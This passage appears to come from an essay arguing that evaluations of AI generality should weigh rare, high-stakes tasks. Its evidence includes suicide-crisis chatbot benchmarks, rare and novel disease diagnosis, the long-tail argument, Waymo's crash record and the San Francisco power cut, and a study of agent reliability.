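If a catastrophic failure is 100 times as harmful as a merely bad one, and acceptable work does no harm, the catastrophic 3% account for 92% of the harm. The factor of 100 is invented, but the true range could be much wider because the experts' examples run from rudeness to bodily injury.

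Patwardhan and colleagues also provide enough figures for a rough calculation of when such failures would wipe out the benefit of using the model. An expert's work cost $361 per task on average. Having an expert try GPT-5 once, review the result and redo it if necessary was 1.18 times cheaper:

- cost with the model: $361 / 1.18 = $306
- saving per task: $361 − $306 = $55
- catastrophic failures: 61% of tasks lost × 3% = 1.8% of tasks
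- break-even harm: $55 / 0.018 = about $3,000 per catastrophe

If reviewers caught no catastrophic failures, the saving would disappear once each failure cost about $3,000, which is much less than the cost of a lawsuit over a wrong diagnosis. The break-even cost per failure rises to about $30,000 if reviewers catch 90% of catastrophic failures, and to $300,000 if they catch 99%.

The calculation also assumes that human experts never make catastrophic mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost comparison ignores the possibility that human work is unsatisfactory. If experts working alone made catastrophic mistakes on 0.8% of tasks, and using the model raised that by one percentage point to 1.8%, the break-even point without review would be about $5,500. The 1.8% is a rough estimate because it comes from applying severity ratings for a subset of failures to all tasks.

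Newer models fail less often. At the 84.9% win rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5, with the same costs and 3% of failures still catastrophic, the saving would be about $220 per task and the break-even point about $48,500. But the 3% might not hold for newer models, because a model could learn to avoid clumsy formatting sooner than it learns to avoid dangerous advice, so a higher win rate alone can't show that a system has become proportionally safer.

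### Whether stakes belong in a verdict on generality

Someone could accept all this and still object that stakes matter for deciding whether to *deploy* a system, while generality concerns what it can do. Scaling up a recipe and calculating a drug dose may require the same arithmetic. A system that multiplies correctly 95% of the time has the same ability in a kitchen and in a hospital, and the hospital rejects it because its patients are vulnerable to mistakes.

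Handovers strengthen the objection. Suppose X learns to recognise the suicidal callers it would mishandle and immediately passes them to a nurse. X still can't help those callers itself, but if a successful handover does no harm, its harm-weighted score rises from 56% to 82%. Anyone who took that score as a measure of range would conclude that X had learned to do far more than it has.

Licensing is an imperfect precedent for the same reason. A licence is permission to practise, and Kane presents licensing tests as a way to protect clients. A surgeon who loses a licence for carelessness may still know more medicine than most doctors. Licensing boards have good reason to use criticality to decide who may practise, but this doesn't show that researchers should use it to decide how general an AI system is.

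However, how often a task occurs and what people pay for it are also facts about the world outside the system. Anyone who excludes stakes for that reason must also exclude frequency and economic value, including OpenAI's criterion of "most economically valuable work". They could still count abilities or kinds of task, but the evaluator would have to decide which ones are worth listing and how finely to divide them.

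Part of what people call stakes is also a matter of ability. A good adviser notices when a routine question about painkillers is really about an overdose, and slows down or calls for help. X's handover requires this judgment. An evaluator can test recognising dangerous cases separately from treating them, because the two require different skills.

How much weight a rare, high-stakes task should get depends on what the verdict is for. O'Neill and colleagues similarly concluded that the choice of weights in doctors' exams depends on what the test should measure. A researcher who wants to know whether new training methods broaden a model's abilities has little reason to give one call from a suicidal person as much weight as thousands of letters. A health service deciding whether a system can take over its telephones has good reason to do so, because a system that can't be trusted with the most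 important calls isn't ready for that job.

A verdict reached for one purpose can mislead people who use it for another. If a laboratory announces that a system matches people at most tasks, a helpline manager may reasonably conclude that it can replace the staff. If the laboratory also published the success rate and the severity of failures for each kind of task, the manager could apply a minimum standard for suicidal callers, however the laboratory defines "general".

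## Two test cases: people in crisis and rare or unknown diseases

The health line example used invented numbers for suicidal callers and rare diagnoses. Researchers have studied real AI systems on both kinds of task, and there is much more evidence on crisis conversations than on rare diagnoses.

### How many people in crisis use ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (August 2026) still used the 0.15% figure. If 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, that is 1.35 million people. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley,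 Belli and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of roughly 1.2 million, which implies 800 million weekly users.

An evaluator who weights tasks by their share of messages would give these conversations a weight of 0.0005. A model that failed all of them would lose 0.05 points out of 100, whether ChatGPT had a thousand users or a billion.

Multiplying by harm gives crisis messages much more weight. If failing on one does 2,000 times as much harm as the average failure elsewhere, they make up half of the total weight. If it does 5,000 times as much, they make up 71%.

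The 0.15% is uncertain. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures a lot, because any method sensitive enough to catch most real cases also flags some people who are not in danger. For example, a detector might catch 99% of users in crisis and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, 1,500 of them in crisis, it would flag 1,485 correctly and 9,985 wrongly. The raw count would give a rate of 1.15%, nearly eight times the true share. People who hide their distress push the estimate down.

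### Crises and emergencies in HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is probably the best-known test of how AI models handle health conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations. GPT-4.1 marks the replies against a total of 48,000 criteria. OpenAI's o3 model scored 60%, while the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 32%.

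How a model responds to suicidal people barely affects that score. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) identified 610 conversations about mental health in the benchmark. Clinicians classed only 19 of them as mainly about suicidality or self-harm, which is 0.38% of the benchmark.

This may even be less than their share of real health questions. About 5% of ChatGPT messages concern health, according to an OpenAI estimate cited in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026). If all the messages with signs of suicidal thoughts belong to that 5%, they make up about 1% of health messages. This comparison of messages with whole conversations is rough, but it suggests that a specialised benchmark doesn't automatically give a rare task more weight.

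Medical emergencies count for more in HealthBench, which tags 482 conversations, almost a tenth of the total, as tests of whether the model refers people to emergency care when it should. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the 453 that a majority of physicians had put in the same category: 139 emergencies, 180 that would be emergencies under certain conditions and 134 that were not emergencies. Five models, accessed on September 21, 2026, had to pick the category for each conversation. OpenAI's GPT Sol scored highest, with 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and GPT Luna scored lowest, with 0.70.

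The models wrongly sent at most 6 of the 134 non-emergencies straight to emergency care. They had more trouble with the conditional cases, recognising between 62% and 86% of them. You et al. switched reasoning off or kept it to a minimum, so the same models might do better with more reasoning. Choosing a category is also easier than writing a reply that persuades a frightened person to call an ambulance.

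HealthBench has a separate worst-case score. The evaluator collects several answers from a model to each question, keeps only the worst one, and averages the scores of these worst answers across questions. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that performance falls by a third on this measure, which would take a model from an average of 60% to 40%. It also reports that behaviour in emergencies remains unreliable.

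The size of the fall depends on how many answers the evaluator collects. A model that answers well 95% of the time has an 81% chance of giving four good answers in a row, but only a 44% chance of giving sixteen. Each person receives only one answer, so the average better predicts how many people get good advice. The worst-case score shows how bad the advice can be for the others, and with more than a million people a week, there will be many of them.

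Doctors' own replies scored lower on HealthBench than those of GPT-4.1 and o3. OpenAI cautions that doctors don't normally answer questions in a chatbot's style. The benchmark also includes so few conversations about suicide that the result is very weak evidence about whether a suicidal person should talk to a doctor or to one of these models.

General progress does not guarantee progress on the mental health conversations either. Flathers and colleagues tested 20 models on them, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 5, and five tied for the lead with scores between 61% and 63%. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 56.8%, below the 62.7% of its predecessor, Kimi K2.6.

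### What makes a good reply to someone in crisis

A refusal to discuss suicide can count as safe behaviour in a test and still leave a person without help. For *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) therefore asked clinicians and crisis counsellors to write the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, a clinician approved a list of things the AI's reply should do, weighted from 1 to 20 by importance. An AI model drafted most of the lists, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of its criteria and added many of their own. A panel of three AI judges decided which criteria each reply met.

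The 25 models ranged from Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in 2025, to Meta's Muse models of 2026. Muse Spark 1.2 met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, the median model 71.4% and Llama 4 Maverick 41.2%. The models were much better at avoiding mistakes than at giving help:

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
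| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Point to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one kind of help that the clinicians had asked for. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with these omissions and found that in 94.5% the model still offered some route to human help. In the other 5.5% it offered none, which is a far worse failure than giving a generic helpline number when the clinician wanted a specific service.

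The median model's success rate depends on the pass mark. It earned 71.4% of the available credit but met every criterion in only 2.3% of conversations. Even Muse Spark 1.2 did so in only 40.4%. Requiring every criterion seems too strict, since the lists include disclaimers mainly because the drafting instructions required them. Averaging is too lenient, because a warm tone can make up for a missing helpline.

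Bentley and colleagues' test, VERA-MH, prevents this by letting the most severe lapse set the rating for each of five aspects of safety, such as detecting risk and guiding the person to human care. A reply that fails to offer crisis resources when someone needs them gets the worst rating for guidance, however kind it is. The test thus applies a minimum standard within a single conversation. When clinicians used it to rate 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, their agreement was 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. They were less sure that the simulated users behaved like real people.

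Rein and colleagues' scores have weaknesses too. Longer replies tend to meet more criteria, and correcting for length drops Muse Spark 1.2 from first place to seventh, though the correction may be too harsh because a good safety plan needs some length. They also found only weak evidence that a reply's total score matches clinicians' overall opinion of it. However, the ranking stays stable when every criterion counts equally, so it doesn't depend on the clinicians' exact weights.

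OpenAI's own test contains more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The October 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of them, up from 77% for the August 2025 version. OpenAI picked conversations likely to provoke bad replies, so the result doesn't show that the model fails 9% of suicidal users. In a separate comparison, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. Across OpenAI's mental health reviews, though, clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which is too little agreement for a pass mark of 99% to mean much.

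### When small changes decide whether help appears

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers wrote 60 descriptions of patients and varied details such as race, sex and whether a friend played down the symptoms, which gave 960 responses. In cases with a single right answer, ChatGPT Health was correct 66% of the time overall, including 93% for patients who needed a doctor within weeks but only 48% for emergencies. In 33 of 64 emergency responses, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital at once.

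Those 64 responses covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and the service underestimated the urgency in none of the 128 responses. Pooling the two sets lowers the error rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure is the error rate for emergencies in general, because the cases weren't a sample of the emergencies that real users bring. Emergencies may be too varied to treat as one kind of task.

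The results on suicidal thoughts are harder to explain away. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner linking to a crisis line, but the banner appeared for only 4 of 14 descriptions of suicidal patients. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the description included no laboratory results, but in none when normal results were added, even though those results were irrelevant to the danger. An evaluator who tested only the version without laboratory results would have recorded a success rate of 100%.

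In other tests, chatbots also did worse on the most serious cases than on average. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave an acceptable recommendation about urgency in 80% of responses, but a complete crisis response in only 12 of 30. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated urgency in 4.7% of responses overall and in 8% of high-risk ones. Part of that second gap is unavoidable, because the overall figure includes cases that need no care, and their urgency can't be underestimated.

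The software around a model also affects how it answers. In March 2026, Cantor and colleagues asked five chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, through the ordinary app and again through the interface that developers use to build their own products. Clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question. The chatbots directly answered the riskiest questions in 4.6% of attempts through the apps and 24.8% through the developer interface. A success rate for "GPT-5.3" or "Claude Sonnet 4.6" is therefore incomplete unless it comes with a description of how people reach the model.

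Added safeguards can also fail. Rein and colleagues describe one service that returned no reply in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34.2% when the user grew more agitated, but only 0.8% when the user was planning suicide. A test that rewards refusals would count every missing reply as a pass. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report of a different failure, in the system meant to warn the parents of teenage users.

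### Comparing chatbots with trained people

A fair minimum standard needs a human comparison, and good ones are scarce. The clinicians' reference replies in DistressBench met 98.7% of the weighted criteria, but the clinicians could see the criteria while they wrote. Rein and colleagues rightly refuse to call this score a human baseline.

*Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* cites a study in which chatbots offered crisis support in about a third of the cases that needed it, while licensed professionals failed less than 10% of the time. But chatbots change quickly, and DistressBench suggests that recent models usually offer at least some route to help.

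The benefit of the human standard is also uncertain. According to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, text-based crisis services staffed by people reduce young people's distress in the short term, but there is too little evidence to say whether they reduce suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Tests of people and of chatbots therefore mostly grade what the helper does. They don't follow the person afterwards, so any weighting by harm relies on a judgement of how much harm a failed conversation does.

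### Rare diseases are common together

US law counts a disease as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the country. The European Union's limit is 5 people in 10,000. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) estimates that rare diseases together affect 400 million people, or nearly 6% of the world's population. Eiz AlDin and Wu (2026) report in *MIMIC-RD* that these diseases affect 1 in 10 Americans.

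If 6,000 diseases each affect 1 person in 100,000, and nobody has two of them, together they affect 6% of people. Under frequency weighting, the group counts for 6% whether the evaluator lists it as one kind of task or as 6,000. But an evaluator who drops every disease that affects fewer than 1 person in 1,000, because each seems too rare to matter, drops the whole 6%.

For a system that answers new patients' questions, the weight for rare-disease diagnosis should be the share of consultations in which a rare disease is the undiagnosed cause. That share is probably much smaller than the 6% of people who have a rare disease, since the 6% includes people who were diagnosed years ago and no longer need a diagnosis.

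Eiz AlDin and Wu tested leading AI models on the hospital records of 145 patients with rare diseases, and the models performed poorly. They argue that earlier tests relied on idealised case studies, which leave out the clutter of a real record. *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* (Shyr, Cassini and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes cases that experts have tidied up from the incomplete information that doctors usually have.

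*Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026) found that older software built specially for rare diseases was still more accurate than language models. The paper appeared in February 2026, so it doesn't cover the strongest models of this autumn. A general model could also pass a difficult case to the specialised tool, much as system X could pass a suicidal caller to a nurse. Both cases raise the question of whether the handoff should count as the model's own success.

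### Tests with too many rare diseases

Most general tests contain too few rare cases to affect the score, but tests of diagnosis often contain too many. Medical journals seldom publish reports of ordinary ear infections, because their readers want unusual or instructive cases. A test built from published cases therefore gives rare diseases far more weight than they have in a clinic.

Studies of rare disease deliberately select rare cases. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 158 hospital records covering nine rare blood diseases. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used 40 rare diseases of the bones and joints. Both studies also examined how a model's suggestions affect physicians' accuracy. These designs are sensible for learning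 about rare diseases, but neither can show how a system would do with a doctor's whole caseload.

*Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Guo, 2026) tested four Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K1.5, on 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung condition, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare inflammation of cartilage. Because the two sets are the same size, a plain average treats the diseases as equally common. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of rarity, because the diseases differ in their symptoms and in how doctors confirm them. Isolating it would take many common and many rare diseases, matched for difficulty.

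The mix can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, the puzzle test has 80 rare cases and 20 common ones, and the clinic sees one rare case in every 100:

| System | Rare diseases | Common diseases | Score on puzzle test | Score in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 70% | 60% | 68.0% | 60.1% |
| L | 40% | 90% | 50.0% | 89.5% |

A developer might produce a system like K by training it on puzzles until it suggests rare diseases even for common symptoms such as a cough. K would score best on the test but would send many healthy people for scans. A hospital that wants a second opinion on baffling patients might still prefer K, because the puzzle test is closer to the mix of cases K would see in that job.

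A battery of published puzzles also leaves out most patients whose illness nobody could identify, because a case usually becomes a good puzzle only after somebody has solved it. A few of those patients may have had a disease that medicine didn't yet know.

### A system trained on medicine up to 1980

A system could have learned the name and description of a rare disease, but a new disease doesn't have them yet. Imagine that a Los Angeles hospital in early 1981 has an AI system that has learned everything known in medicine by the end of 1980. A young man arrives with pneumonia.

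The system might well name the man's illness and recommend the right drug, because the illness is in the textbooks. He has *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a rare infection that doctors of the time knew almost entirely from people with badly weakened immune systems, such as cancer patients. But this man was healthy until recently and has no known reason for a weak immune system. On June 5, 1981, the US Centers for Disease Control published a report on five such men in Los Angeles. They were among the first recognised patients with AIDS, which got its name in 1982. Researchers isolated the virus that causes it in 1983.

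Requiring the answer "AIDS" would fail the system for not naming a disease that no doctor could name in 1981, including those who raised the alarm. If "*Pneumocystis* pneumonia" were accepted instead, the system could pass while missing the most important fact about the patient. A better test would check whether the system recognizes that nothing known explains the infection, says so plainly and alerts someone who can look for similar cases.

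A doctor who saw only one patient would probably have passed only part of this test. A careful doctor would have treated the pneumonia and found the case strange, but a single strange case could mean a hidden cancer or an inherited defect. Doctors could tell that something new was spreading only after an agency had collected reports of several patients from different doctors. Expecting an AI system to infer an epidemic from one patient would hold it to a standard that no person could meet.

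An AI system in hundreds of hospitals, by contrast, might see fifty such patients in a month, so the fair comparison is with the whole network of doctors and health officials. The system would have an advantage over them only if it could compare its cases, which it can't do if each conversation starts with no record of the others.

A study by You and colleagues tested a more basic version of this skill, noticing when there is too little information to recommend anything. It used 135 decision points from the CARE-Bench benchmark, and at 37 of them the right response was to ask for more information. When asking was one of four options, each of the five models chose it at between 0 and 10 of those 37 points. The researchers then asked one model, Jev, separately whether the information was sufficient. Jev correctly identified 36 of the 37 points where it was not, but also wrongly classified the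 information as insufficient at 54 of the other 98.

Missing information is easier to deal with than missing knowledge, since another question or blood test may supply it. Still, the false alarms show that a test for new diseases would have to measure both how often a system raises the alarm wrongly and how often it misses a real case. If 1 patient in 100,000 had a new disease and a system raised the alarm for 55% of everyone else, it would produce about 55,000 false alarms for each real case, and health officials would soon ignore them. A system that never raised the alarm would be just as useless, though its accuracy on ordinary patients would look excellent.

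An evaluator could try to recreate the situation doctors faced in 1981 by removing a known disease from a model's training data and then giving the model descriptions of the first patients. This would be very difficult for AIDS, because decades of later research on immunity and viruses depend on knowledge of the disease. Made-up diseases avoid that problem, but they may be tidier than real ones.

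### What each weighting implies

| Weighting | People in crisis | Known rare diseases | New diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | About 0.05% of ChatGPT messages | Tiny for each disease, possibly a few percent together | Zero, since no past records contain them |
| Economic value | Small by paid time, larger if readiness counts | More than by frequency if diagnosis takes specialists many hours | Almost nothing beyond spending on disease surveillance |
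| Equal weights | The same as any other kind of task | One entry or thousands | One entry, if the evaluator thinks to add it |
| Difficulty | Low for giving a helpline number, high for calming someone | Usually high | Very high |
| Frequency × harm | Half the total if a failure is 2,000 times as harmful as average | High for treatable diseases, lower for untreatable ones | Possibly enormous, but unknown beforehand |

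For people in crisis, the choice between weighting by frequency and weighting by harm matters far more than the exact numbers. Even if OpenAI's estimate of their share of messages were doubled, weighting by frequency would give them only a tenth of one percent of the total weight. Weighting by harm gives them a large share on any plausible estimate of the harm a failure does. A minimum standard would protect them more directly, if the evaluator also decides which lapses are serious enough to fail a reply.

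How evaluators group rare diseases can matter as much as how they weight them. If an evaluator lists 6,000 rare diseases and 1,000 common ones and counts each equally, the rare ones get 86% of the weight, but they get only 0.1% if they are grouped into a single entry. Weighting by harm is less arbitrary here because it gives most weight to the diseases where an early diagnosis would change the patient's outcome.

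None of the weightings works well for new diseases. In 1980, AIDS had a recorded frequency of zero, so multiplying frequency by harm would have given it no weight. Someone could have guessed the chance of a new epidemic and the number of deaths, but those two guesses would have outweighed everything else in the score. It seems better to test separately whether a system can notice a new disease. The test would mix patients whose symptoms no known disease explains with many ordinary patients, and report how many of the unexplained cases the system notices and how many false alarms it raises.

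## The long-tail argument

Each rare disease affects very few people, but together rare diseases affect hundreds of millions. Work in general may follow a similar pattern. The *long tail* is the many kinds of task that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of cases. It gives people who doubt that AI systems are general an argument in three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rare kinds of task together make up much of the work.
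2. AI systems do worse on rare kinds of task than on common ones.
3. A general system can't leave the rare kinds to others.
4. So high scores on common kinds of task don't show that a system is general.

The first two premises are factual claims, while the third depends on what a general system is supposed to be able to do.

### How much of the work is rare

Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of task and their frequency falls as 1/rank. The second most common kind then comes up half as often as the most common, and the thousandth comes up a thousandth as often. The share of cases that the k most common kinds cover is:

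(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100,000)

For the top 1,000 kinds, this is 7.49 / 12.09, or 62%.

| Most common kinds | Share of kinds | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 24% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 81% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

The tail matters even if the evaluator weights tasks by frequency. The 99,000 kinds of task outside the 1,000 most common make up 38% of cases, although even the most frequent of them comes up only about once in 12,000 cases. A system that always succeeds on the top 1,000 and always fails on the rest scores 62% when tasks are weighted by frequency, and 1% when every kind counts equally.

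The result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. English word frequencies roughly follow the 1/rank pattern, which linguists call Zipf's law, but task frequencies don't have to. If frequency fell as 1/rank², the top 1,000 kinds of task would cover 99.94% of cases and the tail would hardly matter. The result also depends on the number of kinds. With a million kinds and the 1/rank pattern, the top 1,000 would cover only 52% of cases, so an evaluator who divides tasks more finely can make the tail look longer.

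Premise 1 is therefore plausible for some lines of work and false for others. On the invented telephone health line, the three rarest kinds of task made up only 7% of cases.

### Rare tasks and rare failures

A system that garbles 100 of 10,000 appointment letters fails rarely on a common task. Another system, also given 10,000 cases, might write every appointment letter perfectly but fail on 100 unusual requests, each of a different kind. Both succeed 99% of the time, but only the second has a gap in the long tail. If the staff run the garbled letters again, most will come out right. The unusual requests will fail again, so the office needs a more capable system or a person to handle them.

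Whether a failure counts as a weakness in the tail or an occasional failure on a common task can depend on how the evaluator divides up the tasks. Drivers cross intersections all day, but they seldom cross one where the traffic lights have lost power. If a car fails there, the failure belongs to the tail only if the evaluator treats dark signals as a separate kind of task. Checking whether the failures cluster can help. If most of a car's failures at intersections happen at dark signals, the evaluator should list them separately.

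### Driverless cars on ordinary streets

Driverless cars are an unusually well-documented test of premise 2. Waymo, the leading robotaxi company in the United States, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Its published differences imply about 3 serious crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers, and about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024. These counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

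Waymo chose the method, and the human figures are estimates that exclude freeways and adjust for unreported injury crashes. An independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also favors Waymo. Researchers took federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and scrapes too minor for a person to report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of the remaining crashes than human drivers. The difference was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

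Driverless cars in Los Angeles are involved in more crashes, but there are also more of them on the road. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports 69 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025. Of this year's 186 crashes, more than 80% caused no apparent injuries, and the Waymo was standing still in 82.

Waymo's cars do very well on ordinary streets, but this doesn't refute premise 2, because the figures cover only the driving that the company takes on. IIHS classes the cars as Level 4, which means they need no human supervision under certain conditions. A Level 5 car could drive under all conditions, but none exists yet. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS figures, therefore limits its results to the vehicles it covered.

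A company can keep hard situations out of its record by not driving in them. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin stop at 11 p.m. When asked why, chief executive Elon Musk said the company was still working on how the cars handle pets that are hard to see at night, according to the Los Angeles Times. That is a sensible precaution, but it means that a low crash rate in Austin would not measure how well the cars avoid those pets after 11 p.m.

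Crash rates also miss some failures altogether. A car that stops and waits for help hasn't crashed, even if it is blocking the road.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Some Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and didn't cross. Others stopped in the middle of intersections, and drivers had to swerve around them. The outage also disrupted cellular networks (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025), and the cars need a connection to reach the company's remote staff.

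Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what went wrong. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

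The cars could evidently do the task, since they did it thousands of times. The rare event was having to do it all over the city at the same time. Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to Waymo (2026). Suppose that each request takes half a minute, so 70 agents can answer 140 a minute. If every car asks once an hour, the agents get 50 requests a minute and have time to spare. If 300 cars in a blacked-out district start asking every two minutes, the total rises to 195, and the queue grows by 55 every minute. (The request rates and times are invented.)

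A weighted average can't show whether failures happen together. The formula S = Σ wᵢsᵢ gives a fleet the same score whether its thousand failures are spread over a year or all happen in one evening. A post from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, says that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing them might have required moving certain cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

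Waymo responded with a software update that gives its cars information about regional outages. The quick repair is evidence against the view that the tail is impossible to fix, but it came after the event. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand some proof in advance that the cars would behave properly in an earthquake.

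One power cut is limited evidence for premise 2. Human drivers were also stuck in the gridlock, and the city advised residents to stay at home, but we have no comparable success rate for human drivers at the dark signals. The episode still shows that a very good record on ordinary days failed to predict what happened during the outage.

### The cost of each extra nine

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the last failures take so long to remove because every "nine" of reliability takes the same amount of work. A success rate of 90% has one nine, 99% has two and 99.9% has three, so each extra nine removes nine tenths of the remaining failures. Karpathy recalled a perfect demonstration ride in a Waymo car around 2014, six years before the company opened its driverless service to the public. He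 estimated that his team at Tesla gained two or three nines in about five years.

If each nine takes two years, a system reaches 90% in two years and needs another eight to reach 99.999%. Someone who watched only the score would see it rise by 90 points in the first two years and by less than 10 in the next eight, and might think the work had nearly stopped.

Karpathy's claim is an experienced engineer's rule of thumb, not a measurement, and it doesn't follow from the long tail alone. In the example with 100,000 kinds of task, a system that masters them one at a time, starting with the most common, must learn about 30,000 kinds to reach 90%. It needs another 59,000 to reach 99%, but only 10,000 more to reach 99.9%, because by then it has mastered most of the list. The actual effort depends on how much learning one rare task helps with the others.

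The number of nines also depends on the unit. Waymo's cars are involved in an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles, which is six nines per mile. The company provides about 400,000 rides over 4 million miles each week, an average of 10 miles per ride, so the same record is five nines per ride. Human drivers have five to six times as many injury crashes per mile, a difference of about three quarters of a nine.

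Patel objected to using self-driving cars as a guide to other AI systems. He argued that much of the time spent on them went into basic perception and common sense, which today's large models already have to a good degree. Moving such a model into a new occupation might therefore resemble taking a finished driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take a decade. Karpathy questioned how much of this the models get without extra work, though he agreed that software spreads far more easily than anything that touches the physical world. The disagreement matters a lot for the long-tail argument. If every occupation needs its own slow progress from 90% to 99% to 99.9% reliability, dealing with the tail will take a long time, but a model that carries its common sense from one occupation to the next could shorten the work in all of them at once.

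### Reliability over two years of new models

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) measured whether newer AI agents are more dependable as well as more capable. An agent is a model that takes actions, such as searching the web or changing a booking. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on GAIA, which has 165 tasks for a general assistant, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. They left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because those contained errors.

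They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some of the agent's tools fail. To measure consistency, they took the share of successful runs on each task, p, and averaged (2p − 1)² over the tasks. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while an agent that succeeds 60% of the time on every task scores 0.04. Both agents have the same accuracy, but a manager could learn which tasks not to give the first one.

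Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Newer models were better at estimating their chances of success and broke fewer rules, but were still inconsistent from one run to the next. Most models handled failing tools well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

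Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall reliability score. They calculate it as:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of violations)

They call safety violations a "tail phenomenon" because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. They therefore treat safety as a hard constraint, in effect a minimum standard. But the agent in their example would still get 0.99 on the separate safety score, because severity runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for the worst. Any useful pass mark would therefore have to be extremely close to 1.

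One objection is that reliability problems will disappear as models become more capable, since a model that never fails is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Their results so far support their position, although the newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. The study also covers only two benchmarks, uses one software set-up for each and relies on an AI model to judge violations.

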